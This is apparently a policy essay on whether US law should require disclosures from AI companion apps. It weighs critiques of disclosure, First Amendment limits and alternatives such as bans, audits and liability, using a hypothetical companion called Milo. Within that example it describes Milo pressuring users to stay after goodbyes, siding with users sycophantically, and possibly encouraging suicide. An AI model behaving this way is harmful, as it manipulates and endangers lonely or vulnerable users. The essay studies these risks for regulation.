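The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think disclosure mandates nearly always fail. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) examines their use in mortgages, medical consent, privacy policies and many other areas. A mandate succeeds only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies convey it well, and people read it, understand it and use it to decide better. Users can drop out at each step. If 40% of users read a notice, half of those understand it and a quarter of those act on it (invented figures), the notice changes what 5% of users do.

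Real figures can be much lower. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in every thousand opened the licence agreement. Shortening the text helps only partly, because it reduces what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call overload, where one disclosure is too long, but not accumulation, where there are too many disclosures. Ruth could read Larkmoor's 61 words in half a minute, but her bank, her pharmacy and every website she visits also have notices for her to read. A very short notice also has to omit the details she would need to judge whether the risk applies to her.

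They also think legislators keep passing such laws because a mandate lets them appear to have dealt with a problem while costing the government little and offending few people. They worry that it can take the place of a rule that would have worked. Ibrahim and colleagues share this worry about sycophancy warnings, which they say may offer "a false sense of protection".

The best answer to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that disclosure can change how companies behave even when it has no effect on customers. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman reached roughly this conclusion in a 2014 review of the research, although they found that companies sometimes changed for the worse. Trans fat labelling is the standard example of success. From 2006, American food labels had to list trans fat, and many manufacturers changed their recipes rather than print a high number. Government researchers found that trans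 fat levels in the blood of white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Labelling was not the only cause, because some cities also restricted trans fat in restaurants.

Larkmoor might react the same way if it had to publish that Milo pressed users to stay after 12 of 200 goodbyes. But chemists agree on how to measure trans fat, and nobody has a comparable standard for emotional pressure or flattery. The critique therefore weakens the case for a general warning to users much more than the case for a required measurement, provided that a standard is agreed first.

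### Blame, fatigue, unsettled science and cost

A warning can move responsibility from the builder to the user. If Larkmoor discloses on screen that Milo flatters people, it can argue that Ruth knew and should have been more careful. OpenAI has already cited its terms of use in answer to the Raine family. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a 1969 federal law on cigarette warnings blocked claims that later advertisements should have warned smokers more clearly, though smokers could still sue for fraud. A federal law requiring chatbot warnings could unintentionally give companies the same protection.

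It could also prevent this with a sentence in the statute. The KIDS Act, which the House has passed, states that it doesn't override state contract, tort or product liability law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). A clause like that would preserve Ruth's ability to sue, but a jury might still be less sympathetic to someone who had clicked past a warning.

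A more practical objection is that people may stop noticing repeated warnings. Goldman (2025), in *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional*, criticises a law that could have required social media companies to show teenagers a pop-up every 30 minutes. He expects teenagers to resent the pop-ups and then stop noticing them. He also thinks that warnings that mention only risks may discourage children from using social media in ways that are good for them. With AI companions, reminders could also distress isolated people, though this has not yet been tested.

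These are objections to rigid schedules and one-sided text, and a legislature can avoid both. Frei and Sparzynski suggest considering reminders only during emotional or intimate conversations. That would mean fewer reminders, but they would appear when they are most likely to hurt. It would be safer to require that the information be easy to find and appear before certain decisions, and to leave the choice of whether to repeat it to builders who have tested repetition.

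Statutes that state scientific conclusions also become outdated when the research changes. MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026) reports that the trade group NetChoice argued in its challenge to the law that the mental health effects of social media are the subject of "intense scholarly and social debate". Research on AI companions is newer, and there is less of it. A legislature that read only Fang and colleagues' correlations might have required the warning "AI companions make heavy users lonelier", although that study couldn't show whether heavy use caused loneliness or loneliness caused heavy use. Legislators can avoid this problem by requiring builders to disclose a dated measurement or admit that they haven't made one.

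Mandatory testing would cost small companies the most per user. If testing costs $100,000 a year (an invented figure), that is 5 cents for each of Milo's 2 million users and $5 for each user of an app with 20,000. Differing state laws would multiply the work. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August and warned of a patchwork. Exempting small companies is a poor solution, because a badly made companion is just as dangerous to each person who uses it, whatever the size of the company. A free public test would help more. Some disclosures, such as where users' messages go, are cheap for every company, and one that can't afford to find this out shouldn't be collecting messages.

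### When the US government can make a company speak

The First Amendment limits what American governments can make a company say, as well as what they can forbid it to say. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three standards that courts apply to such laws. By default, a law that dictates a message faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It rarely can. Laws on commercial speech, such as advertising, face intermediate scrutiny, which means they must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

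The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to say so. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own goods or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

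*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made that standard harder to meet. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice wasn't about the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial topic. California had also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they were unlicensed. The Court ruled against this requirement too, even though the disclosure was true, because the state hadn't shown that it was needed and an advertisement might have had to carry it in as many as 13 languages. Even a law requiring the notice "Milo is not a licensed therapist" could therefore fail if the notice had to appear too often or be too long, or if there was no evidence that anyone was confused.

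Lower courts have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2019 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a notice about phone radiation, despite some scientific disagreement, because it didn't force shops to take sides in a heated political dispute. Courts later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Courts have been more receptive to rules that make companies disclose facts about their own conduct. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Second Circuit, discussing rules that require social media companies to publish their moderation policies, said the policies might be controversial but "the fact that they are what they are is not".

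### One sentence on privacy and one on dependence

Suppose a state required Larkmoor to tell users, "Northgate AI keeps your messages for up to 30 days." The statement is short and uncontroversial, describes Larkmoor's own service, and would matter to someone deciding whether to subscribe. Larkmoor can also prove it with a contract. A court would probably apply *Zauderer* and uphold the requirement.

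Now suppose the state required Larkmoor to say, "AI companions can make you emotionally dependent." This is a causal claim that the trials haven't established, although some users do come to depend on these products. The requirement would also make Larkmoor repeat the state's view of a disputed question, against its own product. A court could well decide that the warning is controversial and apply a stricter standard.

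The state would then have to show that its warning works, and the warning-label experiment could matter in court. A builder could cite it as evidence that labels don't reliably change users' judgments. The state could answer that the experiment was about sycophancy, and that two of the labels made people less inclined to return, which is closer to the purpose of a dependence warning. Neither side would have a study of how dependence warnings affect companion users.

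A third sentence would be easier to defend: "We have not measured dependence among Milo's users." It concerns the same risk but reports what Larkmoor has or hasn't done, which fits Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice that legislators ask companies for facts rather than judgments. Test results fall between the two. "Milo took the user's side in 188 of 400 test quarrels" is a fact, but if a state chose the quarrels, it would also be deciding what counts as being in the wrong.

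### The social media warning cases

Recent lawsuits over warnings mostly concern social media. A Colorado law would have required large platforms to inform users under 18 about social media's effects on the developing brain and on health. A platform could comply by showing a pop-up after an hour's use in a day, or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeating it every half hour. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect (Martínez, 2025, *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). He accepted that protecting children was a compelling aim but applied strict scrutiny, and Goldman quotes his view that Colorado could have encouraged voluntary disclosures or informed children itself.

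The state appealed, arguing that the law required "factual, research-based information" from companies about their own products, according to MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026). Curley (2026), in *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*, reported that 43 states and the District of Columbia supported Colorado. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which wants strong privacy protection for chatbot users, opposed the state. It and other groups called the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). Colorado dropped its appeal on 2 December 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) by WLF, which had filed a brief against the law. The ruling stands, but it doesn't bind other courts.

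NetChoice's complaint against Minnesota's warning law cites the Colorado decision (NetChoice, 2026). The Minnesota law was on hold in July (Hoggard, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*). NetChoice also challenged California's social media warnings in October (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*) and sued New York on 13 November (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

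A state would have a stronger legal case for requiring disclosures about companions than about social media feeds. Feeds mostly arrange other people's posts, which courts treat as a form of editing. Larkmoor designed Milo and sells it by subscription, so a notice about Milo looks more like commercial speech. The science of dependence would still be disputed, however.

The closest case about AI suggests that even a law requiring purely factual disclosures might not survive a First Amendment challenge. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law and thought the summaries were probably commercial speech. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test and warned that xAI could still win. Sokhansanj and Arnold expect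 the appeal to affect other AI transparency laws.

### What other policies could do

Disclosure competes with several other policies, and a legislature can combine them.

| Policy | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | Tells users about data and money; lets outsiders compare products | Leaves the product unchanged unless the builder reacts |
| Prohibiting behaviours | Protects people who never read notices | Needs a definition that a builder can follow |
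| Independent audits | Catch false or outdated claims | Need an agreed standard, and auditors who don't fear losing the builder's business |
| Reports to regulators | Cover details too dangerous to publish, such as how a crisis filter failed | Do little if the regulator lacks staff or powers |
| Liability | Compensates people and reaches harms that no statute foresaw | Slow, and causation is hard to prove |
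| Voluntary standards | Can change as quickly as the products | Careless builders can ignore them |

A ban on pressing users to stay after they say goodbye would protect Ruth whether or not she read a disclosure. Bans on less clearly defined behaviour are much harder to apply. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an early draft of S9051B covered flattery only when it took priority over safety. The final version dropped that condition, so a builder can't tell whether Milo may say "That's a smart question" to a 15-year-old. Adults may also have to prove their age to keep a chatbot that can compliment them.

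Bans also face First Amendment challenges. The Congressional Research Service describes a Ninth Circuit decision that favoured a California rule making minors' social media accounts private by default, but not a rule hiding the number of likes on a post, because the rule about likes restricted particular content. In another case, a federal court dismissed claims about the timing of notifications because it considered the notifications speech. By that reasoning, a legislature could regulate Milo's privacy settings more easily than his goodnight messages, and a ban on flattery would be even harder to defend.

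A required notice is the company's own speech, so it doesn't raise the question of whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. That question does matter for rules about what the chatbot itself says. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that the government may not regulate chatbot speech because it considers the speech misleading or harmful. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, replies that the output isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

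Requiring companies to report privately to a regulator doesn't avoid the First Amendment either. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online businesses assess risks to children and give the state their reports on request. The Congressional Research Service explains that the court objected partly because companies had to give opinions about harm from other people's content. A requirement to report on Milo would concern Larkmoor's own product, so it should be easier to defend, especially if Larkmoor had to provide test results.

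Liability can put far more pressure on a company than a label. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with states over teenagers' addiction to social media (The Colorado Sun, *Colorado will get nearly $615M as Meta reaches $17B settlement with states*, 2026). States have begun to sue chatbot companies too. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against Character.AI's owner as the first by a state. Florida has sued OpenAI, and Calvert thinks other plaintiffs will probably copy that case (*Why Regulate Chatbots?*, 2026).

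But the states had sued Meta in 2023, and the settlement cut short a trial at which Mark Zuckerberg was expected to testify, so the public learned less than it might have. A smaller company may have no money left to pay claims. Kentucky sued Character.AI's owner in 2026, and the company filed for bankruptcy that October, as described earlier. Claimants may have to compete with its other creditors.

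Ambrose, who works at a technology think tank, prefers voluntary best practice to many of these rules and opposes relying on warning labels. An underrated advantage of voluntary standards is that a company's public promise to follow them becomes enforceable. If Larkmoor promises to test Milo every six months and doesn't, the FTC can treat the promise as deceptive. But the companies that most need these standards are the least likely to adopt them.

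### The case differs by limitation

Data practices are the best candidate for a mandate. Larkmoor decides how long to keep chats and whether to train on them, so it can state these practices exactly and a regulator can check them. The same is true of how Larkmoor makes money and how much notice it will give before closing Milo. Even Ambrose, who dislikes warnings, would require chatbots to disclose paid content.

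Crisis failures and sycophancy can be measured, but the results depend on the test, so a legislature could require builders to run a common test and publish the results with the version and date. It shouldn't rely on publication for the worst failures, such as encouraging suicide, because a law that let Larkmoor publish how often this happens and continue as before would be worse than no law.

Dependence is the weakest candidate for mandatory disclosure because nobody knows the probability that Milo will make Ruth dependent. If the share of users who become dependent because of a companion could be 1% or 10%, a required warning that it happens "rarely" or "often" would be a guess. The law could still require Larkmoor to disclose whether it has studied the question and which features it designed to bring people back, since Larkmoor can report both without knowing the probability.

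### Adults and minors

Disclosure lets adults decide for themselves. Ruth may know that Milo flatters her and want to talk to him anyway, and many people find companions comforting. A rule that applies to every user also needs no age check, so she can get the facts without handing over an identity document. Prohibitions for adults are easiest to justify where a product deceives them, for example by promising secrecy or claiming a therapist's licence, because deception undermines the choice that disclosure is supposed to protect. An adult who is already dependent is less free to act on what she reads, which is a reason to require disclosure before she signs up.

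A 13-year-old may not understand a result like 188 out of 400, and she can't be expected to weigh a year of comfort against a risk that researchers can't quantify. Rules about how the chatbot behaves will usually do more for her than a notice. States also have a stronger legal interest in protecting her, though the Colorado case suggests that this interest won't be enough to uphold a badly designed warning.

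Ambrose would give parents much of the responsibility. Parents could set a flag on a child's device telling apps that the user is underage, and a Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, would let them limit time and turn off rewards and notifications. This gives information to someone who can act on it. It doesn't help a child whose parents never open the settings, and it may scare away a child who talks to Milo because she can't talk to her parents. She still needs a few facts in words she understands, especially whether a parent will see or hear about what she types.
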